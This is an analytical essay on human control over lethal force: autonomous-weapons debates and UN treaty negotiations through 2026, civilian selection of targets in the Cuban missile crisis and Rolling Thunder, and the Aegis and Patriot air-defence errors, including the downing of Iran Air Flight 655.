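Merel Ekelhof, who studied how NATO forces select and approve targets, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control in modern war is spread across the targeting process. By the time a pilot takes off on a planned strike, other people have worked through most of the targeting cycle, and the pilot may release the weapon without seeing what it will hit. Many campaigners focus on the operator's control at the moment of attack, but on her account, a demand that covers only the operator misses most of the decisions.

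The Belgrade strike illustrates her point. Requiring a human to release each bomb would have changed nothing, but a reviewer who had to ask how the officer had located the target might have prevented it.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt goes further, comparing a commander's instructions to an autonomous weapon with the directives patients write about their future medical treatment. The commander would deliberate beforehand, set out what the weapon may do in specified conditions, and take responsibility for what follows. This suits attacks too fast for a person to supervise and missions too slow for anyone to stay attentive. But it has the usual weakness of a standing limit, and the comparison with patients is imperfect because a commander's directive affects strangers who never agreed to it, whereas a patient's mostly affects the patient.

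Critics object that if control is spread across the whole system, nobody has it. The engineer can blame the commander's orders, the commander can blame the intelligence, and the analyst can blame the engineer's software. Multiple checks may also catch fewer errors than they appear to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three reviewers each miss an error 20% of the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If all three rely entirely on the same outdated database, their errors coincide and the figure stays at 20%. The reviewers in 1999 were much closer to the second situation.

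Defenders of distributed control have several answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing test rules out a chain in which nobody understands and answers for the outcome. Roff and Moyes would place primary responsibility on the people whose actions most directly connect the parts of the system, and would also hold the wider organisation accountable. Devitt would require a commander to sign for the weapon's limits. These answers work only if one of the responsible people also has enough information and time to stop the attack. A commander's signature for software she does not understand helps investigators identify who is responsible but does very little to protect civilians.

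Ekelhof is right about how armed forces work, and the campaigners have a good reason to insist on human control over individual attacks. Civilians move, vehicles change hands and a building that was empty in the morning may shelter families by evening. Designers and planners cannot know such facts in advance, so somebody still has to check them at the time of the attack, or keep the weapon away from places where they might change.

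### People who can refuse

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that keeping a human in the chain is also valuable because that person might refuse to carry out an attack that a rule, a superior or a calculation favours.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction. Petrov was no better at detecting missiles than the satellites were, but he considered something the warning system's designers had left out and was willing to act on it.

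An engineer can also program a weapon to block certain attacks, such as any within 500 metres of a listed hospital. Such a block might be more reliable than a frightened or obedient soldier, but it covers only the cases that somebody foresaw. A government that controls the software can also remove the block more easily than it could get thousands of soldiers to abandon their scruples.

The argument depends on soldiers actually refusing. People obey bad orders, and an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may never feel that any one of them calls for refusal. Refusal is also in tension with civilian control, because Feaver's principle that civilians have "the right to be wrong" requires officers to carry out foolish orders. The law narrows this conflict, since soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders and may not refuse an order merely because it is unwise. But many attacks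 are legally doubtful without being plainly criminal, and a soldier's refusal in those cases could protect civilians or frustrate an elected government.

### The UN text and the order of three words

States meeting in Geneva have spent years turning these ideas into possible treaty language. In 2023 the CCW's members told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it between meetings. The 18 December version, published in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a warning that no part had consensus until every part did.

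That draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Judgement here is a person's assessment of things like the target's military value or the risk to civilians. Control is the ability to limit where the weapon operates, how long it runs or what it targets, or to switch it off. "Context-appropriate" means that the amount required depends on the situation. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea might need only a person to turn it on and monitor it, while a drone that searches a town for armed men would need far more judgement and control.

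This flexibility made the phrase acceptable to more states but also created the main difficulty, because someone has to decide what a context requires. The American military's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", raises the same difficulty. Delegates were still debating what the UN phrase meant at their September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

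The group adopted its final report by consensus at a session dated 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds this description detailed but unclear. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers components "operating together". The sensors and programs that pass data to a weapon over a network may change from day to day, so it is hard to know in advance which of them belong to the system. Sari thinks a component might count merely because it could help to find a target, and might then need a legal review as part of a weapon.

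The words "without intervention", however, seem to exclude decision-support systems, even if a person approves each recommendation in seconds. Roff and Moyes wrote their second premise about this kind of approval, but the UN description distinguishes systems by whether a human intervenes.

Delegates also argued over word order. The draft had put judgement before control, but the final text refers to "control and human judgment". According to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean peace activist who attended, Egypt warned that states could read the new order as requiring only safety devices on the machine, without human judgement. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted judgement first, while the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted control first.

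The United States got the order it wanted, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People must use that judgement to work out which measures the law requires, and then carry them out. A commander might limit where and for how long a drone may hunt for targets, and ensure that someone can stop it if civilians appear. The addition recovers much of what the reordering might have lost, although it requires judgement in choosing precautions and does not say that a person must choose each target.

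States also disagreed over whether the definition should say "the specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Pakistan preferred "group of specific targets". It argued that a "specific group" could mean everyone who fits a data profile, such as people in uniform or carrying weapons, so a machine that picks individuals from the profile might fall outside the definition. The final text kept "the specific group of targets".

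Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. It also lists what Russia, the United States and others got removed:

- references to the design and development of weapons
- a reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
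- references to international law beyond the law of war

The first of these deletions is a problem for anyone who holds that control is spread over a weapon's whole life, because a text that omits design leaves commanders to control whatever the designers give them. The third removes most of what Roff and Moyes asked of the technology itself. ynet's *ברית מפתיעה*, citing The Washington Post, adds that the two powers also deleted an explicit requirement that a person approve targets identified by algorithms. Human Rights Watch does not list that deletion.

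States that accepted the report did not all accept the same obligations. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted much stricter limits. In a working paper for the session, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026).

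### Britain and the choice of target

Article 36 first used the phrase "meaningful human control" to criticise British policy, and British governments have since avoided promising that a person will choose every target. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. A House of Lords committee went further in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), calling for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. It considered control over deployment essential for both moral agency and compliance with the law.

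The disagreement is about what counts as a choice. Suppose a British officer tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain type in a particular valley during the next hour. Under the ministry's approach, the officer may have exercised adequate control by choosing the type, place and time. Someone who insists that a human choose the target would reply that the officer chose only a category and left the drone to select the individual tank. The difference matters little if the valley holds only enemy armour, but it matters a great deal if the drone's software mistakes farm vehicles for tanks or if a crew is trying to surrender.

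Supporters of the ministry's approach can point to defences against incoming missiles, where a ship's crew could die if someone had to approve each target, and to jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its operator. These are strong reasons against a universal rule, but weaker reasons for giving up the rule in attacks on people, where a delay is often less dangerous and a mistake kills someone.

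In September 2026 British diplomats in Geneva sided with the United States on word order, which fits a policy of letting preset limits serve as control. Britain's position on a treaty is less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, counts European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one in November. It also lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Britain was willing to discuss a protocol it did not want.

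### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for treaty negotiations grew in the year before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the chairman's draft. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 full members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put the number of states supporting a binding instrument at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of these counts come from campaigners, and they measure slightly different commitments, so they show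 the direction of support better than its rate of growth.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most prominent treaty proposal. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Any one of them could block a decision under the CCW's consensus rule.

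Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by the treaty advocates Lex International. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority kept making concessions through the final night. The proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

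States at the conference, which ended on 21 November, agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. A group of governmental experts will write it and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

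Both have a point. States had previously asked the experts only for elements, and they now want an actual instrument by 2028. But the new mandate has no agreed legal form, and the states that resisted negotiations can still block a binding result. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, whereas the diplomats in Antena 3's account say that Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith while American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. Even so, the Americans did not commit to a binding protocol.

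States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did before concluding their convention in 2008. They would get a stronger text, but the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join. The treaty might still influence those countries by making some uses of the weapons disreputable, though it would give nobody a legal right to inspect or restrain their weapons.

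### Washington and Beijing

The United States supports human responsibility but resists new law. According to Antena 3, it said in the week of the Review Conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The two leaders' decisions may matter most, but the United States reported only a discussion, and its delegation in Geneva still hesitated over a binding treaty.

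China sounds more favourable to a treaty. It supported the wording that put human judgement first, and it expressed openness to a new protocol in November. But it may accept only a narrow ban. A 2022 Chinese working paper called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they are lethal, have no human intervention throughout their operation, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features. China could support a ban on such weapons and still develop highly autonomous ones that its commanders can switch off.

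The United States and China have been clearest about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and had no means of verification. It was also a relatively easy promise, because a leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up the most important decision a government can make.

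The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it covers the decision itself but not the information a leader would use to make it. If software assesses a missile warning and recommends a response, a president may have only minutes to question it, and there may be no one like Petrov on duty to say that the warning is wrong.

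## Civilian direction of tactics in Cuba and North Vietnam, 1962–1968

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. He called this a "quarantine" because other states could have treated a "blockade" as an act of war. In *Cordon of Steel*, Utz (1993) records that Kennedy told George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, "Well, Admiral, it looks as though this is up to the Navy." Kennedy left less to the Navy than that remark suggests. His orders formally went through the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to Anderson, then to the Atlantic commander, Robert Dennison, and then to the admiral at sea, but in practice McNamara questioned Anderson in person about individual ships.

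### The quarrel over the quarantine

McNamara later described one of these exchanges to the American broadcaster WGBH. He was in Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room in the Pentagon, and a Soviet ship was due to reach the quarantine line within a day. He asked Anderson how the Navy would stop it. Anderson said that sailors would hail it, presumably in English. If nobody aboard understood, they would raise signal flags, then fire a warning shot, then fire into the rudder. The ship was a tanker, and Anderson conceded that it might catch fire. McNamara told him that nobody was to fire without his personal permission, which he would not give before speaking to the president. Anderson answered that the Navy had run blockades since the eighteenth century and would manage this one if the secretary did not interfere.

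The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the ships rules of engagement and search procedures twelve hours before Kennedy's speech, according to the Navy's report, published as Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*. McNamara objected that the usual procedure was meant for stopping ships, the usual purpose of a blockade. Kennedy wanted to persuade Moscow to remove the missiles without a war, and setting a tanker on fire could have ruined that even if every sailor had followed the manual. Pentagon files released by the National Security Archive (2012) show senior civilians and their military aides working day and night to keep naval and air operations from starting a clash by accident.

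Historians doubt parts of the story. In the version that Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) made famous, Anderson waves a naval manual at McNamara, but McNamara's account to WGBH doesn't mention a manual. The Navy's entries for 22 and 23 October record McNamara's visits and questions but no quarrel. He remembered the destroyer as the *Kennedy*, which the Navy's report places in a supply group behind the line on 24 October. His question about language may have had a good answer, because Dennison put Russian-speaking officers on all the quarantine ships, according to the index to Anderson's oral history published by the U.S. Naval Institute (2018), though the index does not give the date. Anderson gave his own version of the incident in the oral history, so some clash probably took place, but the dialogue comes from one participant's memory.

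*The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962* (Manthorpe, 2013) places some of the events that damaged relations between McNamara and Anderson in Intelligence Plot, an office next to Flag Plot that supplied Anderson with intelligence. Washington's information about the Soviet ships was poor. In a memorandum to McNamara on the evening of 23 October, Anderson set out a plan to intercept the *Kimovsk* and the *Gagarin*, whose approximate positions the Navy had worked out from their radio signals. He added, "From now on, I do not intend to interfere with Dennison". The next morning the CIA director, John McCone, read Kennedy's advisers a note saying that six Soviet ships in "Cuban waters" had stopped or turned back. According to a transcript held by the National Security Archive, he admitted that he did not know what "Cuban waters" meant. The journalist Michael Dobbs later established, in *One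 Minute to Midnight* (2008), that the *Kimovsk* had turned back the day before, hundreds of miles from the American ships.

McNamara also asked for a signal that would tell a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. Vice Admiral Griffin suggested practice depth charges, because nobody knew whether American underwater telephones worked with Soviet equipment. Washington sent the procedure to its Moscow embassy on 24 October for the Soviet government, according to the Office of the Historian's *October 24, 1962*. Three days later, American destroyers dropped small charges around the submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Members of its crew later said they had never heard of the signals. By one officer's disputed account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied. McNamara had chosen the least violent signal available, but it was safe only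 if Moscow passed the procedure on to its submarines.

### How a target reached the president's lunch table

McNamara remained defence secretary under Lyndon Johnson, and both men again treated force as a way to send messages. Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968. Johnson wanted it to slow the movement of men and supplies into South Vietnam, raise morale there and punish the North's leaders for continuing the war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, officials in Washington chose the timing of the first raid and its two targets, both of them minor.

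The Joint Chiefs had proposed a much faster campaign against 94 fixed targets, to be attacked in sequence over about twelve weeks: two weeks on roads and railways in the south of the country, six on the links with China, two on ports and supply dumps, and two on industry outside populated areas. The Pentagon's chief lawyer found the target list consistent with the law of war. Johnson and McNamara rejected the programme as a whole and approved targets a few at a time, first weekly and later monthly.

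*Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) gives the most detailed outline of who did what at each step, though Parks, an American military lawyer, was a severe critic of the system.

1. Air Force and Navy commanders in the region proposed targets to Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and reviewed them.
2. The Joint Chiefs weighed each target's military value and political effects. They often left out targets that they expected the White House to refuse.
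3. Civilians in the Pentagon's office of International Security Affairs reassessed the list and recommended restrictions. Parks complains that they raised the estimates of civilian deaths and aircraft losses without consulting military experts.
4. After McNamara's approval, the State Department checked the list against current peace efforts.
5. Johnson chose the targets at lunch, usually on a Tuesday, with McNamara, the secretary of state, the national security adviser and the press secretary.

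Before the lunch, each target was summarized on a single sheet under four headings: military advantage, risk to American aircraft and pilots, expected civilian casualties, and danger to foreigners from third countries. Everyone at the lunch graded the target under each heading, and Johnson made his choice after the grades were averaged. The group could also set the number of aircraft, the day, the route, the weapons and whether pilots could return for a second attack. When Johnson approved strikes on fuel stores at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, the White House asked for experienced pilots, a cloudless sky and a single line of approach that avoided populated areas.

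General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended only about three of these lunches a quarter before he became a regular member in October 1967. Johnson had the last word, but with Wheeler absent he often skipped the argument with his senior officer that Cohen's "unequal dialogue" requires.

The reviewers also disagreed about what made a target valuable. Military planners wanted to bomb a tyre factory that made 11,000 tyres a year, because North Vietnam had about 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and few spare tyres. The Pentagon civilians calculated that this was only 30 tyres a day, far below the output of an American factory, and gave the target a lower rating. If Parks reports the case fairly, they were wrong to judge the factory by its output alone, since its importance depended on how badly North Vietnam needed the tyres.

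### Forbidden zones and widening authority

Standing limits covered whole areas of North Vietnam. By mid-1967 commanders needed specific approval for targets within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of Haiphong, the main port. Inside these areas were "prohibited" zones of 10 and 4 nautical miles, where the White House permitted strikes more rarely. A buffer zone 25 to 30 miles deep ran along the Chinese border. North Vietnam's surface-to-air missiles had a range of 17 nautical miles, so a battery in the middle of Hanoi could fire at aircraft seven miles outside the inner zone, whose pilots had no authority to bomb it.

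The limits loosened over time, with several reversals. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009), an official history, gives figures for 1967.

| Date | Johnson approved | He refused or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| April 1967 | 10 fixed targets around Hanoi and Haiphong | Hanoi's power plant |
| Early May | 10 targets in the northeast, including 4 repeat strikes | 7 others, though he approved the power plant later that month |
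| July | 16 new targets | Phuc Yen, the main fighter airfield |
| August | 12 targets around Hanoi and 10 near China | All strikes in Hanoi's inner zone from 24 August |
| 23 October | Phuc Yen and 12 targets in Hanoi's inner zone | Closing the port of Haiphong |
| 8 November | 17 more targets around Hanoi and Haiphong | Closing the port of Haiphong |

McNamara told the Senate in August 1967 that the Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 fixed targets and that he and the president had approved 302, or about 84%. By the end of March 1968 the authorised list had grown to 372. These totals count a target approved in 1967 the same as one approved in 1965, so they don't show the delays that mattered to the commanders. Phuc Yen airfield, for example, stayed off limits for more than two years while its fighters harassed American bombers.

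Officers removed some targets themselves. Sharp wanted to attack 24 targets in the Chinese border zone in the summer of 1967. Wheeler tentatively chose 13, the Joint Staff sent ten forward from a revised list, and Johnson approved all ten. Wheeler also turned down Sharp's request to bomb five fertiliser plants, which he thought worthless. Johnson authorised attacks on two small ports, Cam Pha and Hon Gai, that the Joint Chiefs wanted to leave until later. According to Parks, nervous lower-level commanders turned an instruction to avoid targets in populated areas into a ban.

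### Fear of a wider war and the generals' complaint

Johnson feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war, as China had in Korea in 1950. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder* quotes him as saying that control of the targets would let him ease off if China threatened to retaliate, whereas he could not pull back from an all-out attack. The fear had some basis. China sent more than 300,000 soldiers to North Vietnam over several years to repair railways and man antiaircraft guns, and Soviet ships regularly unloaded at Haiphong. American pilots accidentally hit one of those ships in June 1967, and in January 1968 another pilot dropped his weapons close to a second ship because of a map error. American aircraft also strayed into Chinese airspace twice in August 1967.

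Johnson also wanted to limit civilian deaths, partly to protect public support at home. Parks objects that the law prohibited only excessive civilian casualties. He argues that the White House first asked commanders to minimise civilian casualties and then approved only targets where it expected very few. He is right that a political leader may set a stricter limit than the law. But the law as he describes it was very permissive, prohibiting civilian casualties only when they were numerous enough to shock the world's conscience. Under the later Additional Protocol I, minimising civilian harm is part of the duty of precaution.

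The military complained mainly about gradualism, the policy of raising the pressure slowly. Parks writes that it gave North Vietnam time to organise more than 500,000 civilians to repair roads and move supplies, and another 250,000 to man air defences. The government dispersed its stores and imported 2,000 generators before it lost its power plants. Because the White House approved targets a week at a time, North Vietnamese crews could guess the flight paths and place their missiles along them.

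In August 1967, Senator John Stennis's subcommittee heard the commanders in closed hearings and published edited testimony. Sharp said that the bombing was hurting the enemy and that the United States should now attack the ports. McNamara replied that North Vietnam's supply routes could carry many times what its forces in the South needed, and that ships could unload into small boats along 400 miles of coast. He said that most of the 57 disputed targets were minor, or that attacking them would involve too much loss or danger. The senators sided with the officers and wrote that civilians had "shackled" American air power.

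The hearings changed Johnson's decisions even though senators could not order strikes. During them, he approved new targets, lost confidence in McNamara, and brought Wheeler into his inner circle. This resembles the political penalty that Friend and Weiner describe, since a public disagreement with his generals was hurting Johnson politically.

### Did civilian interference lose the air war?

Parks had no doubt that the United States would have won on better terms and at a lower cost if the White House had taken and followed legal advice on what it could attack. Charles Tustin Kamps is more cautious. In *The JCS 94-Target List*, he calls the chiefs' original plan a potentially effective campaign that they could not try for political reasons. Neither view can be tested directly, but the restrictions were relaxed enough in 1967 to allow a partial test, and the results do not support the critics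 of the restrictions.

In April 1967, Wheeler himself told Johnson that American aircraft would soon have struck all the worthwhile fixed targets except the ports. The heaviest attacks came that autumn, when the northeast was more open to bombing than ever. By late September the bombing had cut the cargo that could leave Haiphong from 9,700 to 4,300 short tons a day, yet Cosmas thinks even this lower figure tended to support McNamara's argument. Between 23 October and 20 November the United States lost 48 aircraft over North Vietnam. At the end of January 1968, North Vietnam and its southern allies launched the Tet offensive across South Vietnam.

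Sharp could answer that the pressure came two years late, after gradual escalation had given North Vietnam time to build its defences, and that the port of Haiphong stayed open. Bad weather also compromised the test. Sorties over the northeast fell from nearly 3,000 in August 1967 to about 800 in December, and the monsoon caused much of the decline.

Official studies did not settle the matter. The JASON study, which McNamara commissioned, found that the bombing had no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South, but it did not examine what would happen if the United States cut every import route at once. An Air Force group estimated that without the bombing the enemy could have had 600,000 men in the South by mid-1967. Cosmas observes that such studies tended to reach conclusions that matched the views of whoever had ordered them.

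Two later scholars doubt that freer bombing would have coerced Hanoi. In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the historian Mark Clodfelter accepts that political controls made the campaign less effective, but he also blames the air chiefs. They believed that destroying industry would destroy North Vietnam's capacity and will to fight, although its forces in the South were mostly waging a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. The political scientist Robert Pape argues in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that bombing coerces a government mainly by convincing it that its military strategy will fail. Bombing had little chance of doing that against guerrillas who could choose when to fight, whoever selected the targets.

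Supporters of the generals usually reply by citing the events of 1972. After North Vietnam invaded the South that spring, Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and ordered a new campaign, Linebacker, in which commanders had much more freedom to choose targets and timing. According to Parks, pilots also attacked the guns and radars that North Vietnam had placed on its river dikes, using weapons that spared the dikes. A second campaign followed in December, and the two sides signed an agreement in January 1973.

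But several other things had changed. The invading army had tanks and heavy guns, so it depended on fuel and ammunition that aircraft could destroy. Clodfelter and Pape both treat this change in the enemy's strategy as very important. American aircraft also had better guided bombs, and Nixon was improving relations with Beijing and Moscow, which made Chinese or Soviet entry into the war less likely. Nixon also sought less than Johnson, who had wanted an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. He accepted an agreement that let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South while the Americans left. The comparison therefore does not clearly show what the commanders' extra freedom achieved, and it shows even less about what that freedom would have achieved in 1965.

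The evidence better supports the narrower complaint that the restrictions led to the loss of American lives and aircraft. Pilots had to fly past missile sites that they were not allowed to attack, and many risked expensive aircraft to hunt single trucks because more valuable targets were off limits. In 1966 they flew 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam, only about 1,000 of them against the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised.

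### What Washington knew, and when

A one-page sheet might be enough to decide whether to bomb a bridge, which would still be there the following week, but it was a poor basis for decisions about targets that moved. In 1965 and 1966 pilots could attack a missile site only after photographs had shown that it was occupied, but crews often moved their missiles, which might be gone by the time permission arrived. The delay also affected the estimate of civilian casualties, because people could move into or out of an area between the lunch and the raid.

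Strikes on even fixed targets could be delayed for weeks. Johnson approved strikes on Haiphong's two power plants on 22 March 1967, and aircraft first hit them on 20 April, after delays for weather and politics. He also made some approvals conditional on facts that only people near the target could check. At Cam Pha, pilots could bomb the docks only if every ship was at least 2,000 yards away, so the presence of a Soviet vessel protected the port for about two weeks.

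Yet Washington sometimes had better information than the commanders. Johnson cancelled raids on Phuc Yen in September 1967 because the Romanian prime minister, a possible go-between in peace talks, was in Hanoi. That decision passes Lamb's test for an override, but it is harder to argue that choosing a bomber's line of approach from Washington does.

Officials in Washington did not always tell commanders the diplomatic reasons for their orders. In August 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was passing a secret offer of talks to Hanoi through two Frenchmen. To help the Frenchmen, Johnson ordered a pause in bombing around the city from 24 August. Nobody told Sharp why. Bad weather had left him with a backlog of approved targets, and he worried that a pause would look weak, so he asked to strike additional ones. Johnson refused but let him attack those already approved. When the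 skies cleared on 20 August, American aircraft bombed heavily near Hanoi for three days, and the North Vietnamese cancelled the Frenchmen's visit.

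## Automated air defence errors in 1988 and 2003

Lyndon Johnson could spend a week deciding whether to bomb a bridge in North Vietnam, but a warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile. No president or distant admiral can examine the target in that time. Armed forces therefore automated air defence decades before they used software to pick out buildings and vehicles. The need for speed also contributed to some serious mistakes. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

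### A time budget

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km away and the crew must destroy it before it comes within 5 km. The missile covers those 15 km in 50 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in about 17 seconds at 900 metres per second. The crew has less time than that to decide because, in this hypothetical case, the radar might need 5 seconds to confirm the track, and an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second would need another 5 to travel 5 km.

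| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 20 km to 5 km | 50 s | 17 s |
| Radar confirms the track | −5 s | −5 s |
| Interceptor flies 5 km | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for the decision | 40 s | 7 s |

A crew that wants time for a second shot after a miss has to fire the first one sooner. It then has about 33 seconds to decide when facing the slower missile and no time when facing the faster one.

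An operator with 40 seconds to decide can read the target's speed, height and heading, repeat an electronic identity check and ask a colleague one question, but one with 7 seconds can do little more than accept or reject the label on his screen. Neither has time to consult a headquarters with a fuller picture, work out whether the target could be a scheduled airliner running late, or send a fighter to look.

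Ballistic missiles are even harder to engage. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) writes that the process is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. His view on this point carries weight because he has worked on air defence for the US Army for more than 35 years and is otherwise sceptical of automation.

### Modes and standing orders

Aegis is the US Navy's system for linking a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does a similar job for the US Army on land. Each Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Both systems have modes in which a person must approve each engagement (in the loop) and modes in which the system fires unless a person stops it (on the loop).

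| System and mode | What the software does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, manual | Tracks aircraft and missiles and displays them | It does not fire |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Engages any track that matches criteria the crew has entered | It fires |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Tracks and classifies targets and supports the engagement | It does not fire |
| Patriot, automatic | Carries out the whole engagement | It fires |

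The Aegis entries follow Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), which describes a more recent version of the system and also lists modes between these two. Both Patriot modes let an operator abort an interceptor in flight.

People also choose other settings in advance. They can limit automatic fire to a sector, such as the direction from which they expect an attack. They or the software engineers decide which combination of speed, height, course and lack of identification classifies a track as hostile. Rules of engagement then state when a crew may fire at it.

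These choices can suit one war but not another. Hawley reports that engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where software is more likely to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That instruction changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in the results led it to trust the mode too much. His main technical complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

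### Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988, American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors. After that attack, the United States revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before using force.

On the morning of 3 July, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. At 10:17 Iranian time, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team used the ship's recordings to reconstruct what Aegis had measured and compared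 this with what the crew remembered.

| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | Reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
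| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Warned the aircraft again; the captain held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Soon began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its assigned air corridor. All 290 people aboard died.

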